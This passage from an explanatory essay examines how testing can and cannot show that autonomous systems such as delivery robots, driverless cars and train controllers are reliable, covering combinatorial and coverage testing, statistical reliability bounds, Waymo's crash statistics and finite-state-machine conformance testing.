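For triples, the tester adds a third number, c, and uses a + i × b + i² × c. Larger combinations follow the same pattern. With the simulator from the earlier example, which takes 30 seconds per case, the costs are:

| Values that must occur together | Tests needed, at least | Tests that suffice | Time for the sufficient number |
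|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 121 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,331 | 11 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | 14,641 | 5 days |
| 5 | 100,000 | 161,051 | 8 weeks |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1,771,561 | 20 months |
| All 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 9,500 years |

The 121 tests take an hour instead of 9,500 years, but they can miss a failure that depends on three parameters at once. Suppose the robot fails only at one particular combination of car distance, light level and kerb slope. These three parameters have 1,000 possible combinations, and 121 tests can include at most 121 of them. If each combination is equally likely to be the one that causes the failure, the tests have at least an 87.9% chance of missing it.

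This happened with Remote Agent. The team described the planner's inputs with 20 parameters, picked values for them by intuition, and covered all pairs of those values. One bug depended on three quantities: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the time the spacecraft took to turn towards the first asteroid. The pair tests missed it, and the team found it by luck while putting the software together. According to Smith and colleagues, an equation relating the three quantities would have shown which values to try.

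Still, simple tests found most of the bugs. Tests that tried each value at least once, while keeping everything else the same as in a case known to work, found 104. Tests that covered pairs of values found 25 more, and another 64 turned up in interface tests or by chance during development. The single-value and pair tests together caught 88% of the bugs that produced a wrong plan or no plan in time, but only half of those in the planner's interfaces and search engine. The planner had no faults in flight, although the team had no objective measure of how reliable it was.

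Running the cases took only about half a day's work in a test cycle of nearly six weeks. People spent most of the rest updating the tests after changes to the planner and working out why cases had failed. A million six-way tests would therefore take far longer than their 20 months of simulation unless software could also explain the failures.

Finding out how many factors must combine to cause a failure takes data from real failures. *Autonomous Systems*, a web page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that "all, or nearly all, failures involve no more than six factors", and that testing all combinations of five to seven factors can therefore give high assurance. The failure records behind this claim came from conventional programs, including medical device software, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database.

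The pattern arises in such programs because a faulty line runs only when certain conditions hold, and programmers rarely write rules with more than a few conditions. A neural network computes its output from thousands of pixel values at once rather than through lines of this kind. The small changes that cause errors can be spread over all of those pixels, so there is no reason to expect errors to depend on at most six of them.

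The limit might still hold for descriptions of whole scenes. NIST cites a fatal Tesla crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, the truck's height, and its angle to the car. But people identified those factors after the crash. A tester beforehand would have needed to include truck height on her list, with a suitable value. If each factor had ten values, she would then have needed at least 10,000 tests to cover every combination of the four.

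NIST also cites a 2023 comparison of testing methods for automated driving systems by Klück, Li, Tao and Wotawa. Tests covering triples found every type of fault on their list, while random testing and directed search did not do so in every experiment. This supports covering triples, but it doesn't measure how many failures involve a factor nobody listed. For autonomous vehicles, the six-factor rule is a plausible guess about part of the system.

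### Measuring the program instead of its inputs

Testers can also measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of the program's instructions that ran in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occurred in at least one test, counting the yes and no of each "if" separately.

Aviation uses a stricter measure for its most critical software, modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Every decision must come out each possible way, every condition in it must take each possible value, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the robot may go if its lid is shut and either the road is clear or a police officer is waving it on. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests satisfy MC/DC:

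| Lid shut | Road clear | Officer waving | Robot should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the lid, the first and third only in the road, and the last two only in the officer. With n separate conditions, n + 1 tests can be enough, even though there are 2ⁿ combinations.

These tests would catch many mistakes, but not all. If a programmer wrote "either, but not both" instead of "either or both", the software would pass all four tests but still wait at the kerb when the road was clear and the officer was waving. Coverage measures like this also cannot reveal missing code. If the programmers forgot about trams, the tests could cover every branch of the program without checking how it handles them. MC/DC is also expensive. NIST, citing a NASA study, says that achieving it typically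 takes 85% to 90% or more of the software development budget.

For a neural network, these measures mean very little. The program that runs it is a short set of loops that multiply and add, and a few pictures can exercise almost every line. What the network does depends on its weights, which to the program are only data. NIST (2022), in the description of a research project on the subject, calls statistical and structural coverage measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the difficulties with autonomous systems. (Structural measures are those that, like MC/DC, count parts of the program.)

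Researchers therefore tried neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input switches on. NIST thinks it far from clear that this measure has much to do with correctness or safety, and suspects that it is as poor a guide as statement coverage is for ordinary software. The definition supports that suspicion, because a handful of pictures might switch on every neuron in a 300-neuron network at least once while producing only a handful of the 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns.

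Neuron coverage can also change even if the network's behaviour stays the same. If an engineer adds 300 neurons that never switch on to a network of 300, the network gives the same answer to every picture as before, but a set of tests that had 100% coverage now has 50%. The score therefore cannot by itself measure how well the tests have examined the network's behaviour.

### When a hard test says nothing about an easy one

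Scenario coverage applies the same idea to the road. The tester lists situations within the vehicle's operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and traffic in which it is meant to operate, and calculates what share of them the tests include. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examines how well existing methods do this. Random routes are bad at reaching rare road layouts such as roundabouts, of which the ten maps built into the driving simulator Carla have only two. Counting scenarios can also mislead. A test generator called DoppelTest produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

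Some scenarios are so easy that passing them is not evidence of safety. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and will collide if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at once. They can collide only if their starting distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If the tested car starts 50 metres away and the other starts at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores other traffic will pass about 80% of the tests. Other scenarios are impossible to pass. AV-Fuzzer, a tool that drives other vehicles into conflict with the tested one, produced 192 accidents, and a manual analysis attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles.

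Li and colleagues want tests that are as hard as possible but still passable. They count one test as at least as hard as another if every manoeuvre that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. They apply this to a car that has to give way where it joins or crosses another road. One vehicle is arriving on that road, and another is ahead on the car's own route. In the hardest version, the arriving vehicle is travelling at the speed limit and the one ahead is standing still.

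To go safely, the car must reach the conflict point before the arriving vehicle and then be able to stop behind the vehicle ahead. If the car needs 2 seconds to reach that point and the speed limit is 14 metres a second, the arriving vehicle must start at least 28 metres away. If the car then needs 12 metres to stop, the vehicle ahead must be at least 12 metres past the conflict point. A test with distances of 28 and 12 metres is the hardest in which going is still safe, and larger distances make it easier.

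A pass in that one test can count as a pass in all the easier ones only if the autopilot is what Li and colleagues call rational, meaning that if it succeeds in a hard test, it also succeeds in every easier one. They checked eight open autopilots. Four were modular, with separate parts for jobs such as perception and planning, and four were end-to-end, with a neural network handling most of the processing between camera and controls. None of the end-to-end systems was rational, and neither was Apollo, one of the modular ones. In the kinds of junction or lane change where end-to-end systems failed in this way, they had accidents in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases despite having passed harder ones. Apollo did so in 3.9% of its lane-change cases, and it held back needlessly in 12.7% of its merging cases.

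One end-to-end system, LMDrive, merged successfully ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the testers added a second vehicle 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both, although the added vehicle should have made no difference to a car merging ahead of the first.

Being rational did not make an autopilot safe. All eight autopilots failed some tests close to the point where going first becomes possible, and in one case the failures made up 71.5% of the tests in a scenario type. LGSVL, which counted as rational, broke a safety requirement at traffic lights from every starting position tried.

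Coverage also depends on a second assumption, which Li and colleagues call determinacy. If a car completes a manoeuvre safely, it should also succeed when a test starts from any point along the way. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres a second that brakes at a constant 5 metres per second squared stops in 90 metres. After 14.4 metres it has slowed to 27.5 metres a second and has 75.6 metres to go. A car that starts braking at 27.5 metres a second, at the same rate, also needs 75.6 metres, so one test covers both cars.

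Apollo, a modular system, needed 26.0 metres more to stop when a test started at 27.5 metres a second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. Autoware, another modular system, needed 22.1 metres more. Seven of the eight autopilots lacked determinacy in braking, and all eight lacked it in acceleration. The Carla simulator's own autopilot crossed a junction safely in one test, but collided when a second test began partway through that run with the same speeds and distances.

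This can happen without any randomness, because two cars with the same speed and position can have different data in memory if only one of them has already been braking. At that speed, a car travels the extra 26 metres in a little under a second, and a delay before the brakes take hold could account for much of that distance. A tester who restored only speed and position would not know that she had left something out.

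If the assumptions held, they would greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the tester varies four quantities, with 100 values each: the car's own distance and speed, and the distances of the two other vehicles. That makes 100 million tests. If the autopilot is rational, she needs only the hardest distances of the other vehicles, which leaves 10,000 tests. If it is also determinate, she can start every test from the greatest distance, which leaves 100. If starting faster also always means arriving sooner and needing more room to stop, she can test perhaps ten speeds and draw conclusions about those in between. However, none of the eight autopilots had both properties.

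Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees are currently impossible, and that developers should design autopilots to be rational and determinate. The eight systems are too small a sample to show what the best commercial ones would do, and the tests covered only simple conflicts with one arriving vehicle. Even so, anyone who infers that an autopilot will pass easy tests because it passed hard ones now has to give evidence that that autopilot is rational, and further tests can refute this but not prove it.

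### Test suites with a guarantee

For some software, a finite set of tests can prove correctness. A complete test suite is one that every correct implementation passes and every faulty one fails at least once, if certain hypotheses about the software hold. In *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) work through the example of a controller for an autonomous freight train. The controller receives the train's position and speed, the point up to which it may travel, and a warning of any obstacle on the track. Its only outputs are to accelerate, brake or do neither.

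The method begins with a model of what the controller should do. The conditions in the model, such as "faster than the maximum speed", divide all possible inputs into 28 classes, and the controller has six different states. An algorithm then generates about 600 tests, compared with 614,656 possible sequences of four input classes. Each test has at most four steps: up to two to reach a state, one to try an input there, and one to check which state the controller has moved to. If the hypotheses hold, the guarantee is as good as a proof.

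One hypothesis is that the real program uses the same conditions as the model. Suppose the maximum speed is 22 metres a second but a programmer typed 23. If the test for that class uses 25 metres a second, the controller passes, even though it may let a train travelling at 22.5 keep accelerating. Another hypothesis is that the program has no extra states. If it also counts obstacles and stops responding after the fifth, four-step tests are too short to reveal the fault. In both cases all 600 tests could pass, and the tester could not tell from the results that the guarantee no longer applied.

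A tester who suspects extra states can allow for them, but the suite grows exponentially with their number. With 28 input classes, each extra state can multiply the number of tests by up to about 28, so allowing for three could mean 13 million tests. Eder and colleagues avoid this by analysing the source code to find how many states the program has and which conditions it uses. The guarantee therefore depends on analysing the program as well as running it. That is practical for a train controller with a page or two of rules, but a trained network has no short list of conditions to read.

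The guarantee also covers only whether this one component's program matches the model. Eder and colleagues do not recommend complete suites for testing a whole system, partly because the algorithm takes the shortest way to each state, even if a real train could not get there that way. In one test, the controller receives a report that the train has almost reached its destination, one step after a report that the destination was still far away. Another test ends while the train is still accelerating. Every test begins by switching on the power, and none follows a train through a whole journey.

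## How much failure-free operation would show that failures are rare enough?

Testers can estimate how often software fails even if they can neither try every case nor prove that a few cases represent the rest. They pick test cases at random, in the proportions in which the robot will meet them in service, and count the failures. The number of possible cases hardly affects how many tests they need, just as an opinion poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one. The number of tests depends on how rare the failures have to be.

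Suppose the robot fails on a fraction p of its crossings, and each crossing is independent of the others. The chance of n clean crossings in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. If pn is 3, that chance is just under 5%. So after n clean crossings the tester can reject every failure rate above 3/n, because a robot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. This 3/n is the 95% upper confidence limit. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. With 3,000 clean crossings, she can claim at 95% confidence that the robot fails no more than once in a thousand crossings. If it fails once during the test, the 95% limit rises to 4.7/n, and with two failures to 6.3/n.

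Dijkstra objected that a sample can miss whole classes of critical cases. If 3,000 random crossings miss a class, though, that class probably makes up less than a thousandth of all crossings. That may still be too many, since a fleet that crosses a million streets a day could meet such cases up to a thousand times a day.

The bound also assumes that the test cases come in the same mix as in service, that the oracle catches every failure, and that the trials are independent. These conditions are easy to break. A thousand crossings of one street on one dry afternoon are not independent, because whatever made the first one easy made the others easy too.

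### A billion hours

Civil aviation has one of the hardest targets. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the flight control requirement as a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing that a system meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, at NASA, published the best-known version of this calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their system is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or an average of one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested in parallel. A failure-free run long enough for 95% confidence would take those 10,000 copies about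 342 years. Butler and Finelli note that budgets for testing such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

The time needed also depends on how often the system has to respond to an input. If testing one input takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, 32 years for one input an hour, and more than a million years for ten inputs a second. Flight controllers and cars are closest to the last case.

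Some nuclear systems rarely have to act. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British power station, does so only when something goes wrong in the reactor, so engineers state its reliability per demand. For 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands, they need about 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of this size on the Sizewell software.

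### Counting the bugs already fixed

Software rarely runs without failure at first. Developers find a bug, fix it and test again. Reliability growth models are meant to use this history to estimate how reliable the current version is, by fitting a curve to the past failures and extending it to the present.

Butler and Finelli fitted curves to the failure rates of six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix, on 0.26% after its third and on 0.077% after its sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cuts the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At that pace, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but the late bugs appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, finding just the last bug that must be fixed to meet the target would take between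 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the curve holds at failure rates far too low for anyone to have checked it.

Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in real projects. After 40 failures in testing, one command and control system had an estimated average of 289 seconds until its next failure, and the testing up to that point had taken 22 times as long. After 130 failures, the average was 1,054 seconds, and the total testing time was 70 times as long. Frequent bugs appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In a set of IBM products that he cites, about a third of the bugs would each have appeared only once in 5,000 years of running.

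He also objects, even when the target is modest, that a fix can introduce a new fault, and the earlier failure history can't show how bad that fault might be. The cautious course is to treat the program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free operation since then.

In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that software that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing. Their Bayesian argument starts from an opinion about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. Under the same assumption, the chance of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). For a robot that has run for 1,000 hours without failing, that chance stays above 99% for only about the next ten hours.

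Getting a better answer from the same test requires a more favourable starting opinion. The simplest way to include that opinion in the formula is to add extra failure-free hours to t. To claim a rate of one failure per billion hours after 10,000 hours of testing, an engineer needs a starting opinion worth nearly a billion failure-free hours. The test then supplies about a hundred-thousandth of the evidence, and the rest comes from her starting opinion.

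### Three programs instead of one

Engineers build very reliable hardware by duplicating less reliable parts, and the same approach can be tried with software. Three teams write three programs from one specification, and a voting device follows the majority. The system then fails only if at least two programs are wrong at once. Suppose each program fails on one input in a million, independently of the others. Any given pair fails together on one input in 10¹², and there are three pairs. At one input a second, the system would fail about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Testers could check each program to the one-in-a-million standard in about five weeks.

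Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If all three programs always failed on the same inputs, the system would fail 3.6 times in a thousand hours, more than 300,000 times as often as if the failures were independent.

A feasible test also cannot show that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, joint failures would occur about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually occur once in 10⁷ hours, a 100-year test has only about an 8% chance of revealing even one. The testers would probably conclude that the programs were independent, and would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

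John Knight and Nancy Leveson therefore tested independence at failure rates high enough to measure. They obtained 27 versions of one program and ran a million inputs through them. On average a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

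One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Another, subtler reason is that some inputs are harder than others, which Littlewood says makes versions fail together even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on 7% of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.07% of all inputs, as in the experiment. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about one input in two million. Instead, they fail together on about one in 20,000, because both versions' failures come from the same hard 1%.

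A second version still helps. In this example, both versions fail together about one-fourteenth as often as either fails alone, and experiments also show some improvement from diversity. But finding out how much it helps a particular system requires measuring joint failures directly, which takes the same billions of hours for the aviation target. Sensors have a similar problem, since heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

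Littlewood describes an arrangement that needs a weaker assumption, in which a complex main system has a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands and engineers put the chance that the backup is faulty at 1 in 100, the two together fail at most once in a million demands, even if a faulty backup fails every time the main system does. Multiplying the two figures assumes only that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup contains a fault. Sizewell B has such a pair, with hard-wired circuits backing up 100,000 lines of software. The 1 in 100 is still a judgement, and the method is useful only where a very simple backup can keep the system safe.

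### Lower targets and earlier knowledge

Sometimes engineers can accept a less strict target. The original requirement for the Sizewell software was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The experts agreed that their evidence supported only one in 1,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was enough.

Road safety also has a less demanding baseline than aviation. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. At 25 miles an hour, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the aviation target rate.

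Engineers also seldom start in complete ignorance. They know how the developers worked and may have proofs for parts of the program. Conservative Bayesian methods, which Littlewood, Peter Bishop and others developed, use this knowledge by asking experts for only one or two figures and assuming the worst about everything else. Suppose experts are 90% sure that a shutdown program has no faults, but will not say how bad it might be otherwise. After n demands without a failure, the worst possibility is a faulty program that fails about once in n demands, which is often enough to matter but still gives it about a one in three chance of passing the test. Allowing for this possibility, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 0.04/n. If every failure rate had seemed equally plausible at the start, it would be about 1/n, so the experts' opinion lowers the figure as much as making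 the test 25 times as long would. If they are only 50% sure, the chance is at most about 0.28/n.

Few people would be 90% sure that a network for recognising pedestrians never misses one. For a driverless car, the opinion would have to be weaker, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value r. The worst case consistent with that opinion is a rate of r, and a failure-free run much shorter than 1/r cannot bring the estimate far below r.

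Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, draws on work at a British defence laboratory to argue that engineers should quantify software reliability wherever they can. Analysts without a figure for the software often enter an absurdly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹. In his example, the software and a mechanical part back each other up, while another component, with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, can cause the system to fail by itself. If analysts enter 10⁻³¹ for the software, that component seems to account for almost all of the risk, so engineers try to improve it. But if the software and the mechanical part each have a failure rate of 10⁻², they fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴ (assuming independence), which is ten times the rate of the component the engineers chose to improve.

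Enough tests can sometimes be run quickly. For 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in a million, Ashmore requires 4.61 million successful tests. His test system ran 320 a second on each processor core, so 32 cores would finish in under eight minutes. This approach works for a small control algorithm whose answers a program can check, provided the tests match the mix of inputs in service. For software that runs continuously, the requirement becomes 4.61 million hours of failure-free operation, which he describes as "stretching the bounds of plausibility". Ten thousand cars driving around the clock could accumulate those hours in under three weeks, but they would have to be allowed on the road before there was enough evidence that failures were rare.

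### How many miles?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to match or beat human drivers. The table shows the miles needed at 95% confidence, with the human rates per 100 million miles at the top. (The last row also allows a 20% chance that the test fails to detect a real improvement.)

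| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most the human rate, if the cars have no such event at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

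The first row is the 3/n bound, since three divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The other rows are much larger because testers need enough accidents to measure a rate. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, showing it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show the cars are safe by test-driving them before release, although pilot studies might be an essential intermediate step.

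Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that testers should count crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and air bags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. About a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. This requires far less driving, but it assumes that a driverless car's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than a human driver's. That assumption would be false for a car that avoided many minor collisions but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian at full speed.

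Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected to the statistical distribution used in RAND's estimate of billions of miles and in similar estimates from Mobileye and Volvo. Using crash data from several countries, Young calculated that validating a fleet against a goal of no fatal crashes would take miles "only in the millions" in the United States or China, but 1.9 billion in Sweden, where the death rate is very low. The estimates differ partly because they are for different kinds of fleet. RAND's estimate for a fleet with no deaths is also in the millions, at 275 million miles. Its estimate of billions is for a fleet that does kill people, but less often than human drivers do.

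### What 271 million miles can settle

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now covered almost exactly that distance. It reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, whoever was at fault. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, that amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes and 55 fewer serious ones.

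One can calculate from those figures how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. For deaths, the table below uses RAND's national rate, which includes many kinds of road where Waymo's cars do not drive.

| Distance | Injury crashes | Crashes with serious injury or death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five areas to June 2026 (271 million miles) | 1,026 | 58 | 3 |
| The last three months of that (50 million) | 190 | 11 | 0.5 |
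| Atlanta to March 2026 (5.4 million) | 20 | 1.2 | 0.06 |

By the 3/n bound, a clean record is good evidence only where the human figure is at least three.

Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, against the 1,026 expected at the human benchmark rate. With numbers this large, chance could shift the 82% reduction only to between 79% and 85%. The human benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty. Waymo applies a 32% correction to it for injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but without that correction the reduction would still be about three-quarters. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the advantage.

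The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Because there were so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The figures are also relevant to Bishop's assumption. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious, compared with 5.7% for human drivers, so its injury crashes have been milder so far.

Independent research using less data supports Waymo's newer figures, though it did not check them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by American car insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for people. Injury crashes were 81% lower, though Clubic notes that in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. A peer-reviewed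 analysis of 56 million miles, which eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises, found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to separate fatal crashes from serious ones. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* recounts from federal records that in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. Even if that was the only death in the 271 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. Not counting this death, because the Waymo car did little to cause it, would lower the limit to 1.10.

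If nobody else dies, the limit will reach 1.09 after about 435 million miles. At 50 million miles a quarter, that will happen less than a year after June 2026. Showing that the death rate is 20% lower would still take billions of miles, although a much larger improvement would take fewer miles to show.

Critics also question which human drivers Waymo compares itself with. Some cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) point out that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than a careful person in a new car, but it matters less to a city that wants fewer injuries than its current mix of cars and drivers produces. Koopman adds that summary statistics can be publicity that plays down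 edge cases and traffic jams. David Harkey, the insurance institute's president, thinks the cars have been safer at a limited scale, but that the current system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### New software and new cities

The 271 million miles go back to 2019, and the software has changed since then. Under a strict reading of Littlewood's rule, every update resets the count to zero. Suppose the current version had driven only the last 50 million miles. Human drivers have enough injury and serious crashes over that distance for the record to show a large improvement in both, but they have so few deaths that a record without any would prove almost nothing.

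The strict rule discards too many miles when an update changes only, say, how the car picks up passengers, while full pooling keeps them all even when an update replaces the whole perception system. A developer who wants to keep the old miles needs an argument, based on something other than the mileage, that the change could not have made the car worse at whatever those miles tested.

A good safety record in one city may not show that the cars are as safe in another. By March 2026, Waymo listed 80.6 million miles in Phoenix but only 5.4 million in Atlanta. Human drivers covering the Atlanta distance would have about one serious crash on average, and none about a third of the time. The claim that the cars avoid serious crashes as well in Atlanta as in Phoenix therefore relies mainly on the Phoenix data. That may be reasonable for two cities with similar junctions and weather, but it is harder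 to defend for a city with long winters. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo says that it practically never snows in the areas it compares, and that it cannot adjust for every difference, such as the time of day.

The comparison also leaves out freeways. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo crash in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, so counting crashes there would not have revealed the problem.

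## Why do some failures need one particular sequence of inputs?

Software with a memory can fail because of something that happened several crossings ago. Failure rates per mile or per crossing don't account for this, because they are calculated as if each trial were an independent draw from the same mix of streets, cars and weather.

Suppose the delivery robot's programmers want to guard against a stuck radar that keeps reporting a car that isn't there. They program the robot to restart its radar whenever it has had to turn back from the road three times in a row. The restart takes two seconds, during which the robot relies on its camera. If a dark car arrives at dusk during those two seconds, the robot may drive out in front of it. If the robot had turned back only twice, it would have waited for the same car at the same distance and in the same light.

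If the robot turns back at one crossing in 50, and each crossing is independent, a run of three begins at about one crossing in 125,000. But on a busy street, a robot that has just turned back will probably have to do so again. If the chance of a repeat is one half, a run of three begins at about one crossing in 200. A team that switches the robot off between tests will miss the fault at either rate, because each test starts the count at zero.

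### The combination lock

The extreme case of such a fault is the combination-lock machine, which goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 paper on "gedanken-experiments" (thought experiments). According to Lee and Yannakakis in *Conformance Testing*, that paper introduced the basic framework for testing machines with memory.

Suppose a machine has ten possible inputs, the digits 0 to 9, and fails only after eight particular digits in the right order. Each correct digit moves it one state further, and a wrong digit sends it back to the start. It looks the same from outside until the last digit. In lecture slides, Yannakakis (2006) gives the general result that a tester must try all dⁿ⁻¹ combinations for a machine with d inputs and n states. An eight-digit key needs nine states, so there are 10⁸ combinations, and a random eight-digit test triggers the failure once in 100 million attempts. At one attempt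 a second, that takes 3.2 years on average, and a tester who had worked at random for that long would still have a 37% chance of having found nothing.

Coverage can be high even when testing misses the failure. Pressing each digit once gives 100% coverage of the inputs. Combinatorial testing is little better at finding the key. If the tester treats the eight positions as parameters, 14,641 tests cover every combination of values in any four positions, but the chance that one of those tests is the full key is only about 1 in 6,800.

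How often she resets the machine also matters. If she resets it after every eight random digits, she needs 800 million digits on average. If she never resets it, she needs about 111 million, because a new attempt can begin at any point. If she resets it after every seven digits, the failure never appears. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* makes the same point about faults that involve extra states. Finding them may take long test sequences, and a reset splits a long sequence into short ones. Testers have good reasons to start each test from a clean state, since it makes failures easier to repeat and explain, but it also hides faults that build up over a working day.

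The lock is so hard to solve because nothing visible changes when the tester gets a digit right. If the machine displayed its current state, she could work out the digits one at a time, in at most 80 attempts.

### Faults behind states that nobody knows about

The lock example shows why testers can't guarantee that software is safe without assuming something about how it works inside, even though nobody deliberately programs a robot to fail on one secret sequence of inputs.

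Conformance testing checks whether a black box behaves like a design with a finite number of states, as Eder and colleagues did for their train controller. Lee and Yannakakis point out that this is impossible without further assumptions, because for any test, however long, some faulty machine would behave correctly throughout and go wrong on the next input. Testers therefore usually assume that the black box has no more states than the design. Its only possible faults are then steps that produce the wrong output and steps that lead to the wrong state.

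Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile to show what happens when the assumption fails. The turnstile is either locked or unlocked, and a visitor can insert a coin or push the bar. One standard method produces five tests for it, which are certain to catch any faulty turnstile with up to three states:

- coin, coin, coin, push
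- coin, coin, push, push
- coin, push, push, push
- push, coin, push, coin, push
- push, push, push

Vaandrager and Melse then construct a faulty turnstile with five states that passes all five tests. It goes wrong when a visitor pays, pushes through, pays again and pushes again. The fourth test contains exactly those actions, but it begins with a push on the locked bar. That push should make no difference, but in the faulty machine it leads to a different state, from which the turnstile works correctly.

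Moore already knew that the amount of testing needed to allow for extra states grows exponentially with their number. Frederick Hennie wrote in 1964 that further work was needed before such tests would be practical for machines whose number of states might increase appreciably. With later methods by Vasilevskii and Chow, the amount of testing grows moderately with the size of the design, but only if the number of extra states is fixed.

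Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so assuming only a few extra states is unrealistic. One forgotten variable could double the train controller's states from six to twelve. If each of the six extra states multiplies the number of tests by 28, the original 600 tests become about 290 billion.

No choice of tests can avoid exponential growth altogether. The extra states may form a combination lock inside an otherwise correct machine, which then gives a wrong output only after one particular sequence of inputs, the combination. Tests that omit even one possible combination cannot rule out the machine that fails on it.

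Vaandrager and Melse propose limiting how far away the extra states are instead of how many there are. They assume that every state lies within a few steps of one that the tester can reach by a known route. For a model of the software that handles internet connections in the FreeBSD operating system, with 55 states and 13 inputs, a limit of two steps covers faulty versions with up to 9,309 states. Unknown to their designers, two widely used methods already give this stronger guarantee, but the method that produced the five turnstile tests does not.

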